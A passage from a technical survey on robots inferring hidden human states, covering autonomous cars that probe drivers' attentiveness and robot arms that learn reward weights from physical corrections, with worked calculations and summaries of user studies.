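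Grouping drivers by style discards the differences within each group. When a car edges towards them, one attentive driver may slow down while another speeds up to close the gap, and a car about to merge has to predict which will happen. A driver who fits neither style also gets a label, just as a robot divides its belief among the wrong goals when the right one is missing from its list. A belief of 0.95 in "attentive" means only that this style explains the driving much better than the other does. The hand-made weights add uncertainty, since nobody fitted the distracted style to people who were distracted. Sadigh and colleagues note that this could be done with demonstrations from drivers whose state was known.

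### Scoring a short stretch of driving

The value of braking now depends in principle on the rest of the journey. Sadigh and colleagues simplify this by assuming that the driver plans only N steps ahead and already knows what the autonomous car will do in those steps. The driver's total reward over the N steps is R(x, u_R, u_H; θ). The driver's predicted response is the sequence of controls that maximizes R, and the probability of other sequences falls exponentially as their reward decreases. The car takes the first step of its own plan, observes the driver, updates its belief and plans again from the new positions.

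The model cannot account for any reason for acting that lies beyond its horizon. If a driver slows down for an exit 400 metres ahead, the model may treat the slowing as caution towards the autonomous car. This is the error of scoring a prefix without its cost-to-go. It probably does less harm here than in reaching, because the two styles differ in how they treat nearby cars, and that difference shows within seconds. The model also simplifies by assuming that the driver knows the car's plan in advance, whereas real drivers see a nudge only once it has begun.

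The denominator of the observation model matters when comparing these styles. They differ only in the weight on a penalty, which is smaller for the distracted style, so any action has at least as high a reward under that style as under the attentive one. If an observer compared exp(R) directly, every action would therefore favor the distracted style or neither. Dividing by the integral of exp(R) over all possible responses corrects this, because the integral is also larger for the distracted style. Laplace's method can approximate the integral.

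### Choosing actions for what they reveal

The car's uncertainty about the driver is the entropy of its belief, H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log b(θ). Measured in bits, this is 1 when two styles are equally likely and 0 when the car is certain. At each step the car's reward is

H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λ × r_goal

where r_goal covers the driving task, including the avoidance of collisions. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment. Dividing through by λ gives the equivalent form in which a weight multiplies the information instead. The planner maximises the expected total over its horizon, averaging over the current belief.

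Suppose the car assigns equal probability to the two styles and can either edge towards the driver's lane or stay where it is. The braking probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Car's action | Attentive driver brakes | Distracted driver brakes | Expected entropy afterwards | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Stay | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |

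After a nudge, the chance that the driver brakes is 0.55. If the driver brakes, the belief in "attentive" rises to 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, which has an entropy of 0.68 bits. If not, the belief falls to 0.05/0.45 = 0.11, with an entropy of 0.50 bits. The expected entropy is 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.60 bits, so the nudge is expected to provide 0.40 bits of information.

Sadigh and colleagues' planner does less computation because it considers only the best response under each style. In the example, it would assume that an attentive driver brakes and a distracted one does not, and would calculate the reduction as 0.41 bits.

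If the nudge reduces task reward by 2 units and λ is 0.1, the weighted loss is 0.2 and the car nudges. Once the belief in "attentive" has reached 0.95, the same nudge would remove only 0.09 bits on average, which is less than 0.2, so the car stays in its lane. The car therefore tends to stop probing once it has identified the other driver's style.

Nobody programs the car to nudge. When the cars are far apart, the collision penalty is close to zero whatever the driver does, and both styles predict the same driving. Only by coming closer can the car make the predictions differ. On a highway it edges into the driver's lane or brakes in front of a driver behind it, and at a junction it inches forward. The planner finds such movements by following a gradient, for which it must know how the driver's best response shifts when the car's controls change. At the best response u_H* the slope of R is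 zero, and differentiating that condition gives

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R/∂u_H²)⁻¹ × ∂²R/∂u_H∂u_R

This avoids solving the driver's problem again for every small change in the car's plan.

### Tests with simulated and real drivers

Sadigh and colleagues compared this active car with a passive one in three scenarios: nudging in on a highway, braking on a highway and inching into a junction. The passive car updated its belief in the same way but chose its actions only to avoid collisions. When simulated drivers followed one of the two reward functions exactly, the active car reached a more accurate belief in every case, while the passive car sometimes settled on the wrong style.

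Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each drove under all four combinations of active or passive car and attentive or distracted driving. In the distracted drives, they played a game on a mobile phone. Averaged over both kinds of car, the car's belief that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The active car's belief was closer to the truth than the passive car's in both cases, significantly higher when the driver was attentive and significantly lower when the driver was distracted.

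The recorded movements explain the difference. Attentive drivers kept farther from a car that nudged in or braked in front of them, and tended to slow down and wait when it inched into the junction. In the passive condition, attentive and distracted people drove much more alike. The active car also changed its behaviour as the evidence came in. When the driver was distracted, the car returned to its own lane, braked less, or stopped at the junction and even backed up.

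The study measured beliefs, but a better belief is useful only if it makes the car drive better. *Planning for Cars that Coordinate with People* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), an extended account of the research, reports that active information gathering also improves efficiency. The 2016 paper does not claim that the method solves the full POMDP better than competing methods, and it describes the optimisation as close to real time but still too slow.

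### Keeping the weights continuous

*LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020) fits the computation into a fraction of a second without grouping. It estimates three continuous parameters for each nearby driver: desired speed, desired lane position, and the weight on staying clear of other cars. The paper uses this weight as a measure of aggressiveness, with a low weight meaning an aggressive driver. An unscented Kalman filter updates a single Gaussian belief over all these parameters.

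Sadigh and colleagues have the driver respond to a known plan, whereas LUCIDGames models traffic as a dynamic game in which each driver minimises a cost that depends on what the others do. A solver called ALGAMES computes the predicted motion as a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver can lower their cost by changing only their own plan. No formula connects a driver's parameters θ to the resulting motion, so the derivatives that an extended Kalman filter needs are hard to obtain. The unscented filter needs only the solver's output at a few chosen values of θ, called sigma points.

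For q parameters there are 2q + 1 sigma points, one at the current mean and the rest in pairs on either side of it, at distances set by the covariance. The filter solves the game for each point to predict the next state of the traffic, then compares the weighted average of these predictions with what the car observes. The size of the correction to the parameter estimates depends on how strongly the parameters and the predictions vary together across the points.

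In a simple example, the only unknown is a driver's desired speed, with a mean of 30 metres per second and a standard deviation of 4. The simplest weighting gives equal weight to the points at 26 and 34 and none to the middle one. If the desired speed is 26, the game might predict that the driver will be travelling at 28.6 metres per second after the next step, and if it is 34, at 29.4. The covariance between desired speed and prediction is then 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The variance of the prediction is 0.4² = 0.16, plus 0.04 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, which makes 0.20. The Kalman gain, the amount by which the estimate moves per unit of prediction error, is 1.6/0.20 = 8. If the driver's speed turns out to be 29.2, which is 0.2 above the average prediction, the mean rises by 1.6 to 31.6. This one observation reduces the variance from 16 to 16 − 8² × 0.20 = 3.2, and so the standard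 deviation from 4 to about 1.8.

The number of sigma points grows linearly with the number of drivers, but the computation needed to solve each game grows with the cube of the number of players. Le Cleac'h and colleagues timed the combined update of belief and plan for a merge from a ramp, solving the games in parallel on a 16-core processor.

| Cars, including the robot | Hidden parameters | Sigma points | Mean time per update | Updates per second |
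|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 7.6 ms | 132 |
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 26 ms | 38 |
| 4 | 9 | 19 | 87 ms | 11 |

Nineteen points are far fewer than a grid over nine parameters would need. However, the standard deviation of the update times exceeds the mean in every row, so some updates take far longer than average.

The researchers ran 50 simulations each of overtaking, merging and avoiding an obstacle. Over 12 seconds, the median error in desired speed fell by a factor of 100 and the error in desired lane by a factor of 20, but the error in aggressiveness only halved. Predictions of the next three seconds of driving were about 4 metres off at first, but within about a second they were nearly as good as those of an oracle that knew the true parameters. Assuming that every car would continue straight at its current speed gave predictions almost as good as LUCIDGames' for overtaking, but clearly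 worse for merging and with about twice the error around an obstacle.

The filter is slow to learn aggressiveness for the same reason that Sadigh and colleagues' car resorts to nudging. When the cars are far apart, every sigma point leads to the same prediction, so the covariance is zero and the filter doesn't update its estimate. Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, since aggressiveness affects the prediction only when the cars are close, and by then the filter can measure it. The argument holds for predicting the next few seconds, but it is weaker for a car deciding whether to enter a gap, because that decision depends on how the driver would react if the cars were closer than they have been so far.

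LUCIDGames handles this problem by driving cautiously. The sigma points already provide a spread of possible trajectories, so the planner fits ellipses around them and keeps the car outside. While it is unclear whether the other driver will go first, the ellipses cover both possibilities and the car slows down. The ellipses shrink as the estimate improves. This makes the car safer without testing the other driver, but it takes some extra time.

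A single Gaussian poorly represents a belief that a driver is probably either very aggressive or very timid, so Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest a mixture of Gaussians instead. All their drivers were simulated and chose their actions by solving the same kind of game that the filter assumes, though with noisy estimates of one another's objectives. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the filter would work on people whose driving is not an equilibrium of any game.

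### What knowing the driver is worth

In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants for Autonomous Freeway Driving*, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) use simulation to measure how much a perfect estimate would improve the driving, which an engineer might want to know before building either system. An autonomous car has to cross a four-lane freeway from the rightmost lane to the leftmost. Eight parameters describe each of the other drivers, including desired speed, following distance and politeness. These parameters are settings in a rule-based traffic model, not reward weights, but they have the same role as θ.

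An omniscient planner that knew every driver's parameters set the upper bound on performance, and the baseline planner treated everyone as a normal driver. When both averaged 0.5 hard braking manoeuvres per trip, counting those by any car, the omniscient planner reached the far lane 9.0 seconds sooner than the baseline, in half the time. When both took an average of 10 seconds to reach the far lane, the omniscient planner's trips had half as many hard braking manoeuvres.

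A real estimator could capture more of this gain when drivers' traits were correlated. The researchers tracked the parameters with a particle filter. When a single level of aggressiveness fixed all eight parameters, the filter captured the full gain. When the traits were independent, a planner that used the whole belief captured about half of it, and one that used only the most likely particle did little better than the baseline. Independent traits were harder to infer because drivers spend most of their time near their desired speed. This makes the speed easy to estimate but gives almost no evidence of how they would respond to a car cutting in.

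These results matter for grouping drivers by style, because a style assumes that a driver's traits are correlated. With a correlation of 0.75 between traits, Sunberg and colleagues estimated only one aggressiveness value per driver, and the car still recovered most of what it lost by not knowing the parameters. Two or three styles may therefore be enough if real drivers are about that consistent. If they are less consistent, a car could watch a driver for a long time and still be unable to predict the one reaction that matters, and probing would be more useful.

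In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) repeated the comparison with a stricter task, three lane changes within a kilometre, and ran 5,000 simulations for each setting. Their best planner, an approximate POMDP solver called POMCPOW, typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50 per cent, compared with planners that did not estimate drivers' traits. Unlike QMDP, POMCPOW can choose an action in order to learn, but it did better than QMDP only in certain cases, mainly when traits were independent. Its advantage was limited because the car could change lanes without taking otherwise worse actions to learn about other drivers. Passive estimation with a good planner thus provided much of the benefit.

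Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested a planner with wrong assumptions about how much drivers vary. Performance fell clearly when the simulated drivers varied more than assumed, and hardly at all when they varied less. They conclude that the prior should cover a wider range of drivers than the engineers expect to meet. A prior made up of two similar driving styles would be too narrow.

### Probing crowds and limiting the risk

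Sadigh and colleagues' planner handles one person at a time, and at each step it must optimise the car's plan with an optimisation of the driver's response nested inside. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, extend the idea to crowds of pedestrians. They describe each person by three continuous personality traits and, like Sadigh and colleagues, replace the continuous space with a list of representative values. A neural network trained on simulated crowds predicts how someone with given traits will walk, which removes the need for nested optimisation. The robot samples possible paths, predicts each person's response from the average of its belief about their traits, and picks the path that best balances information, progress and safety.

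Planning ten time steps ahead took 0.075 seconds for one person, 0.192 for ten and 0.463 for thirty. Ji and colleagues report that the earlier method took about 0.3 seconds for one person and five time steps. In simulation, probing lowered the error in the estimated traits by 29.2 per cent on average and the entropy of the belief by 79.9 per cent, compared with the same robot without the information term. The robot's uncertainty thus fell much faster than its error, so a planner should not treat low entropy as proof of a good estimate. The advantage of probing was largest in sparse crowds. With 100 people present, they reacted to one another so often that a passive robot learned nearly as much.

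*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) uses a two-level belief about the other driver. The upper level covers intents, such as yielding or merging aggressively, and the lower level covers ways of carrying out each one, such as yielding by slowing gradually or by braking hard. This keeps some of the variation that a flat list of styles loses. The car again acts to reduce entropy, but every probe is subject to a limit on conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst outcomes in a set of simulated futures. In the reported settings, these are the worst 5%.

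The experiments covered 500 simulated merges and 500 crossings of a junction without signals for each of four planners. The proposed planner safely completed 96 per cent of the merges and 94 per cent of the crossings. An earlier planner that probes for information without a risk limit completed 82 and 78 per cent, and the best rival completed 92 and 88 per cent. The proposed planner's average merge took 2.0 seconds, compared with 4.7 to 6.8 for the others, partly because the car accepted smaller gaps.

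A success rate of 96 per cent means 20 failures in 500 merges. Chakravarty and colleagues report that some failures were crashes, and that the planner does worst in dense, very fast traffic, where the car has little room to probe and may misread an aggressive driver. The simulated drivers reacted deterministically and predictably to probes. The risk limit also relies on the car's own predictions, so it protects least against drivers the model describes badly.

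### Whether a car should test other drivers

Probing is most informative about distraction when an attentive driver would have to react and a distracted one would not, but a distracted driver might then hit the car. In Sadigh and colleagues' objective, a large enough gain in information can outweigh the safety term. Their simulated car backed away from distracted drivers, but only after it had begun to test them. Sadigh and colleagues call safe exploration crucial and leave it to future work. A firm limit such as Chakravarty and colleagues' is a better answer in principle, if the predictions behind it are sound.

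Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) object to the discourteous driving of such cars as well as to the danger. Older planners predicted what people would do and stayed out of their way. Cars that account for their effect on others have begun to cut people off and inch forward at junctions, which Sun and colleagues attribute to cost functions that consider only the autonomous car's own safety and driving quality. If they are right, the problem is in r_goal, not in the inference. A reward that also penalized delaying or alarming the other driver would make the car probe less often and more gently.

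A standard reply is that a car on a public road influences other drivers whether or not its designers plan for it. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues make this point in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, and observe that cars which only keep out of the way tend to drive defensively and opaquely. Sadigh calls influence a key aspect of safe interaction that the industry usually overlooks in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*. This is a good reason to model the influence, but it does not settle which uses of it are acceptable, since a designer who knows that a nudge will make people brake is responsible for choosing it.

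Chakravarty and colleagues say they want the car to steer people's decisions towards outcomes it rates as safer. At their junction, the car edges forward to signal that it will go first, and the other driver yields. In their merge example, the car's belief about the other driver moves from aggressive through neutral to cooperative within a single manoeuvre. That looks more like a driver changing their mind than revealing a fixed intent. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a driver who gives way to a car that is already moving may not be cooperative in general. Sadigh and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem when they warned that probing might turn a defensive driver into an aggressive one, but their filter has no prediction step to follow such a change.

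There is little evidence about how people feel when a robot probes them. Sadigh and colleagues did not ask their participants about this. In Ji and colleagues' study, 20 people steered a figure through a simulated crowd without being told that the crowd might contain a robot. Afterwards, 80 per cent said that none of the other figures had behaved unacceptably. However, the researchers had set the robot to seek less interaction, and the participants were in no physical danger from a collision.

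Probing can also get in the way of the task. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) criticise planners that maximise information gain because the robot may take many actions that don't serve the person's goal. Their robot looks for states in which people with different goals would act differently, and guides the person there while continuing with the task. In cooking and hide-and-seek, it inferred goals earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with. A driving equivalent might be a car that has to change lanes anyway and signals early, while the other driver still has room to ignore it.

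## Learning reward weights from physical corrections to a robot arm

A person working beside a robot arm can reveal a preference more directly than a driver in the next lane can, by pushing the arm. If it carries a mug of coffee too high above the table, for example, the person can push it down. Impedance control, the most common controller for such contact, makes the arm give way like a spring and return to its planned path when the person lets go. The plan doesn't change, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued that people push an arm because its reward function is wrong, so the push is evidence about the right one. An arm that learned from the push could carry the mug lower for the rest of the task.

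Here θ is a vector of continuous weights on features such as the mug's height, its tilt and its distance from a laptop, rather than one of a short list of goals or styles. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the full derivation of a rule that updates these weights in real time, along with simulations and two user studies.

They start from a POMDP. The visible state x contains the positions and velocities of the arm's joints, and θ is the hidden part. The robot applies torques u_R and the person applies torques u_H, which are zero when nobody is touching the arm. The reward at each step is θ · φ(x) − λ‖u_H‖², where the second term penalises human effort. The observation model is the Boltzmann one, applied to the combined action:

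P(u_H | x, u_R, θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_R + u_H; θ))

The state for a seven-joint arm has 14 dimensions, plus one for each reward weight. Losey and colleagues note that solvers could not find exact solutions within a second even for a toy problem with four state dimensions.

### From the full problem to a one-line rule

Under the QMDP shortcut, the robot plans with its current belief and updates that belief whenever the person pushes. Like the shared-control system of Javdani and colleagues, it never moves in order to learn. The shortcut also keeps the robot from relying on the person's help. A robot that solved the full POMDP would predict future pushes and could plan for them to move the arm, but people want the task done without having to intervene.

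Next, the robot replaces its belief over the weights with the MAP estimate, a single weight vector, and plans the trajectory with the highest total reward under it. An impedance controller then follows this trajectory. After each update, the robot replans the whole path from the start of the task. If it replanned from the arm's current position, every position the person pushed the arm into would become part of the plan, and the arm would offer no resistance. This resistance lets the person feel where the plan leads and whether it needs another correction.

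The likelihood of a push still depends on Q-values, which would require planning for each θ. Losey and colleagues avoid this by turning the push into an intended trajectory, the path that the person would presumably have liked the arm to follow:

intended = planned + μA⁻¹U

U contains the push at the current step and zeros elsewhere. μ sets how far a push bends the path, and the matrix A determines how the bend spreads to neighbouring waypoints. Suppose a path has five waypoints, each 40 cm above the table, with the first and last fixed. If A measures changes in velocity, a push that lowers the middle waypoint by 10 cm also lowers its two neighbours by 5 cm.

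The observation model now scores trajectories. With Φ for the total of each feature along a trajectory, it is

P(intended | planned, θ) = exp(θ · Φ(intended) − λ‖intended − planned‖²) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) integrates the numerator over every trajectory the person might have intended. Laplace's method replaces this integral with the value of the integrand at the planned trajectory, which is exp(θ · Φ(planned)), and the width factor is left out. The likelihood becomes

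exp(θ · [Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)] − λ‖intended − planned‖²)

The last term doesn't contain θ and drops out of the comparison. With a Gaussian prior of variance α around the initial weights θ₀, and treating separate pushes as independent given θ, the MAP estimate maximises

θ · Σ [Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)] − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

where the sum covers all pushes so far. The slope is zero when θ = θ₀ + α Σ [Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)], so each new push adds one term:

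θ(new) = θ(old) + α(Φ(intended) − Φ(planned))

If the intended path has more of a feature than the planned path, the weight on that feature rises. Bajcsy and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had reached almost the same rule in other ways. In coactive learning, for instance, a system proposes an answer and a user returns a slightly better one. Those earlier methods improved the next attempt at the task, whereas Bajcsy and colleagues' method changes the attempt in progress.

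### A worked update

For the path with five waypoints, the features are the total height of the three free waypoints, in metres, and the total tilt of the mug along the path, in radians. The robot starts with no preference about height and a weight of −0.50 on tilt, so it tries to keep the mug upright. The person pushes the middle waypoint down by 10 cm and accidentally twists the wrist a little. With α = 1, the update is as follows.

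| Feature | Planned | Intended | Difference | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.20 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Tilt | 0.00 | 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.50 | −0.45 |

Height now lowers the reward, so the next plan keeps the arm lower along the whole path, including the parts that the push did not bend. The update takes one subtraction per weight and one new plan, so updating ten weights is hardly slower than updating two. A grid of candidate values for ten weights would be far too large.

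### What the approximations cost

Losey and colleagues measured the loss in a simulation simple enough for a fuller solution. A point robot carried a cup across a plane, and the simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table. The fuller solution kept a belief over θ and used it to compute the QMDP policy offline. Regret is the reward lost compared with the path the person wanted. When the person's pushes followed the observation model, normalised regret was 0.55 for the fuller solution and 0.62 for the real-time rule. Both did much better than impedance control without learning, and the researchers call the difference between them negligible by comparison.

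The comparison tests only some of the approximations. The fuller solution was also a QMDP, so the comparison does not measure what a robot could gain by acting to learn. The fuller solution also had only one unknown weight, which it restricted to 0 or 1. With many continuous weights, where the real-time rule is most useful, the fuller solution takes too long to compute, so there is no benchmark.

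The Laplace approximation is probably the least accurate step. It should be centred on the best trajectory for each θ, but the rule centres it on the planned trajectory, which is best only for the current estimate. The log-likelihood is therefore linear in θ and has no peak, and the implied posterior is a Gaussian whose variance stays at α however many times the person pushes. Nothing in the rule stops a weight from growing, either. The weights settle because the new plan is better and the person stops pushing.

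A second simulation tested whether the robot needs to learn a reward or can simply adopt the intended trajectory as its new plan. The simulated person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop. Adopting the intended trajectory improved the path a little at a time, where the person pushed. The robot that learned a reward needed fewer corrections, and after four it followed the desired path without help.

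### Unintended learning

The tilt weight in the worked example changed by accident. It's hard to precisely guide an arm with many joints, so most pushes alter several features, and the rule treats every change as deliberate. Losey and colleagues call the result unintended learning. The person may then have to push again to restore a preference that the robot had correct at the start.

Their remedy assumes that each push is meant to change only one feature. Ideally, a person who wants to change the weight θᵢ would shift the features in the same way that changing θᵢ would shift the features of the best path. Computing this shift takes too long during a task, so the researchers assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The most likely target is then the feature that changed most, once all features are on comparable scales. The robot updates only that feature's weight. In the example,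 the height weight would still fall to −0.20, but the tilt weight would stay at −0.50.

In 100 simulated tasks, a noisy person wanted the cup closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. This person corrected the robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. With a person who made no errors, the two rules produced the same behaviour. Updating one weight at a time can also do harm, because the robot learns only the accidental change if that change is the largest, and someone who wants to change two things has to push at least twice.

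### Tests on a real arm

Ten people took part in the first user study, which Bajcsy and colleagues originally reported. They corrected a seven-joint arm that tilted a cup in one task, held it too high in another and moved it over a laptop in the third. Each movement lasted 15 seconds, and each participant made two attempts per task with a learning arm and two with ordinary impedance control. Only one weight was wrong in each task, so there was no need to choose which weight to update.

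Participants pushed the learning arm with significantly less force and for significantly less time, and its path was significantly closer to the desired one on the relevant feature. Their ratings, on seven-point scales where higher is better, were more mixed.

| Quality rated | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little effort | 1.25 | 5.10 |
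| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The first three differences are significant, but the last is not. One participant said that after a hard enough push the arm seemed to "fall into another mode". A change in θ̂ can alter the whole remaining path at once, and the person sees only the resulting movement.

The second study compared the two learning rules with 12 people. The arm's reward depended on path length, height above the table and the angle of the cup. In one task only the height weight was wrong, and in the other the height and angle weights were both wrong. The researchers told participants how each rule worked but not how to correct the arm.

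When both weights were wrong, updating one weight at a time produced final weights significantly closer to the true ones and lower regret for the path planned from them. When only the height weight was wrong, the overall accuracy of the final weights did not differ significantly. Updating one weight at a time protected the cup's angle better but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported undoing fewer mistakes. However, they used about as much force and time with either rule, and the paths the arm actually followed did not differ overall in regret.

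The experimenters needed to know the true objective to measure regret, so in both studies they chose it themselves and showed participants the path that the arm should take. But reproducing a path they had just seen is easier than expressing a preference of their own, which may be vague or change during the task. All but one of the 22 participants had technical backgrounds. The features were also few and easy to recognise, and the robot already had the right ones. If a person had pushed the arm for a reason outside the feature set, the rule would still have changed some of the available weights.

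### Restoring the uncertainty with a Kalman filter

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, describe a case where a MAP estimate is not enough. A laptop stands next to a table, and the person pushes the arm away from the laptop. This also moves the arm away from the table, so the estimate changes for both. The robot then avoids the table, although the person may have been happy for it to cross there. A robot that tracked its uncertainty could be confident about the laptop and unsure about the table.

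Their method replaces the point estimate with a Gaussian, which a Kalman filter updates. The state is the weight vector θ. It stays constant from one correction to the next apart from small random changes with covariance M, which allow for a person who isn't sure what they want. The observation is the feature total of the corrected trajectory, which the filter models as the total for the best trajectory under θ plus Gaussian noise with covariance N. The update has a familiar form:

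θ(new) = θ(old) + K(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

This is the earlier rule with the fixed learning rate α replaced by the Kalman gain K. The gain depends on the current covariance P and on a matrix H, which contains the rate at which the features of the best path change with each weight:

K = (P + M)Hᵀ [H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹ and P(new) = (I − KH)(P + M)

Suppose a single unknown weight has mean 0 and variance 1. Raising the weight by 1 raises the best path's feature total by 0.5, so H = 0.5. Let the noise variance be 0.25 and M be 0. The person makes three corrections, each raising the feature total 0.3 above the current plan's.

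| Correction | Variance before | Gain | Change in weight | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

With a fixed rate of 1, the weight would have moved by 0.30 each time. The filter gives each new push less influence as evidence accumulates. If M is above zero, accumulating evidence never reduces the gain to zero, so the estimate can follow a person whose preferences drift. If the arm passes so far from the laptop that the laptop's reward weight doesn't affect the path, H and the gain are both zero, and the variance does not shrink.

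With several weights, the covariance matrix also gives the uncertainty about combinations of them. If the laptop and table features always change together, the corrections determine only a mixture of the two weights, and the variance of the difference between them stays large. A correction made where the two objects are farther apart would reduce that variance. The fixed-rate rule does not track this uncertainty.

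However, the filter makes a stronger assumption about people than the fixed-rate rule does. It treats a correction as a noisy version of the best possible path, while the fixed-rate rule assumes only that the correction improves on the plan. The filter also needs more planning. The unscented version, which Losey and O'Malley used in their simulations, has to find the best path at every sigma point, much as LUCIDGames has to solve a game at each one. More recently, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applied an extended Kalman filter to the parameters of a reward model that learns from comparisons between trajectories.

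The robot can use the covariance P in two ways. Before a correction, it can choose a starting position or a virtual scene that should reduce P the most, because the formula for the new covariance doesn't contain the correction. Afterwards, when nobody is there to correct it, it can plan cautiously. It finds the best reward it could obtain under the mean weights and under the weight vectors one standard deviation away in each direction, then plans for whichever weights give the lowest. In the example, the robot would stay away from the table as well as the laptop.

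Losey and O'Malley tested the filter on simulated people who broke its assumptions by moving only the worst waypoint towards its place on the best path. The filter still reduced the error in the weights and the regret faster than the fixed-rate rule, whose rate they matched to the filter's average gain. Choosing among 48 scenes helped most when the robot had a good estimate of one weight and a poor estimate of the other. No real people took part, and the simulations updated the estimate once per corrected trajectory, with a new scene each time, so they do not show how the filter performs when several pushes arrive within one movement.

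### Pushes that belong together

The derivation of the fixed-rate rule multiplied the likelihoods of separate pushes, as if each depended only on θ and the current plan. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives a case where this assumption is badly wrong. Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag to the wrong side of a table. The person can move only one arm at a time, so they push the first towards the right place, which squeezes or stretches the bag, then push the second to restore the bag's shape. Taken alone, the first push is evidence that the person doesn't mind squashing the groceries.

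The original POMDP does not solve this problem. Its observation model assumes that the robot will behave optimally after each push, so it leaves no room for a push whose side effects the person plans to repair with the next one. Li and colleagues instead score the sequence as a whole. After K pushes u₁ to u_K, with intended trajectories ξ₁ to ξ_K, the score is

D(θ) = Σ dᴷ⁻ⁱ R(ξᵢ; θ) − c Σ ‖uᵢ‖²

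R is the total reward of a trajectory, c sets the penalty on effort, and d reduces the influence of earlier trajectories, so the last one has the most. The intermediate trajectories still count because people avoid doing serious damage while working toward a good result.

The likelihood of the sequence is exp(D(θ)) divided by a normaliser. Laplace's method approximates the normaliser by the exponential of the highest score of any sequence of K pushes under θ. To find that sequence, an optimiser must choose both the times and the directions of the pushes. Li and colleagues do this before the task begins, by sampling possible times and optimising the pushes for each. They store the results for a set of candidate weight vectors, so the robot computes only the numerator during the task.

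Nine people each corrected the two arms five times. The method picked the right one of three candidate reward functions 82 per cent of the time. Treating pushes as independent gave 31 per cent, about chance, and performed worse as more pushes arrived. A third method, which waited until the end and compared the final trajectory with the original, gave 53 per cent. In a browser simulation with 15 people, the final trajectory was almost as informative as the sequence of pushes when there was only one robot to correct. It was much less informative with two, because people could not fix everything, no matter how well they chose their pushes.

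This accuracy again requires a fixed list of candidates. The stored normalisers also depend on the robot's initial plan, so each new scene needs a new set. The fixed-rate rule has neither restriction and is preferable when one push can express what the person wants.

### Keeping the estimate stable

Even when a push concerns the right feature, the person can push too hard. The estimate then overshoots, the next plan is wrong in the opposite direction, and the person has to push back. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, analyse this as a stability problem. They treat the estimate as the state of a dynamical system that should settle at the true weights θ*. If the current error is e = θ* − θ and the update adds αg, the error shrinks when

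α²‖g‖² < 2α(e · g)

With a single weight, this means the step has to go in the right direction and be less than twice as long as the error. Suppose the true weight is 1 and the estimate is 0. A step of 1.5 overshoots but reduces the error from 1 to 0.5, while a step of 2.5 increases it to 1.5. The set of human actions that satisfy the condition is called the basin of attraction.

The robot doesn't know θ*, so it cannot check the condition during a task. StROL instead trains a neural network in simulation beforehand. It draws true weights from a prior and generates noisy human actions that might teach them. The network learns to add a correction to g so that as many of these actions as possible reduce the error. The correction is never larger than the original step, so it can at most cancel or double that step. During the task, the robot applies the modified rule after each push, with hardly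 any extra computation.

The designer must supply both the prior and the model of human error. Mehta and colleagues tested how much these choices matter using 250 simulated drivers and 100 simulated users of a robot arm. StROL was significantly more accurate than plain gradient updates and the one-at-a-time rule when people behaved roughly as they did in training. When the true weights came from a different prior, it did about as well as the alternatives.

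Twelve people then corrected a real seven-joint arm in three tasks with three or four unknown weights. They spent less time correcting the arm when it used StROL than when it used the one-at-a-time rule or a rule that ignores pushes that no available weights explain. StROL also had lower regret, and participants rated it as more intuitive to teach. With the other two rules, some participants gave up after a few corrections. As before, the experimenters had shown everyone the desired path. StROL's prior included the objectives of the first two tasks but not the third. The reported averages combine all three tasks, so they are weak evidence about how StROL handles preferences that its designers did not expect.

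StROL uses the prior to widen the basins around likely preferences, which makes the robot more tolerant of clumsy pushes but also pulls its estimate towards those preferences when the person wants something else. Mehta and colleagues warn that an unbounded correction to the learning rule could make other preferences impossible to teach. They suggest weakening this correction for people who push the arm precisely, but the robot would then have to estimate the person's skill along with the reward.

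### Evidence that a push leaves out

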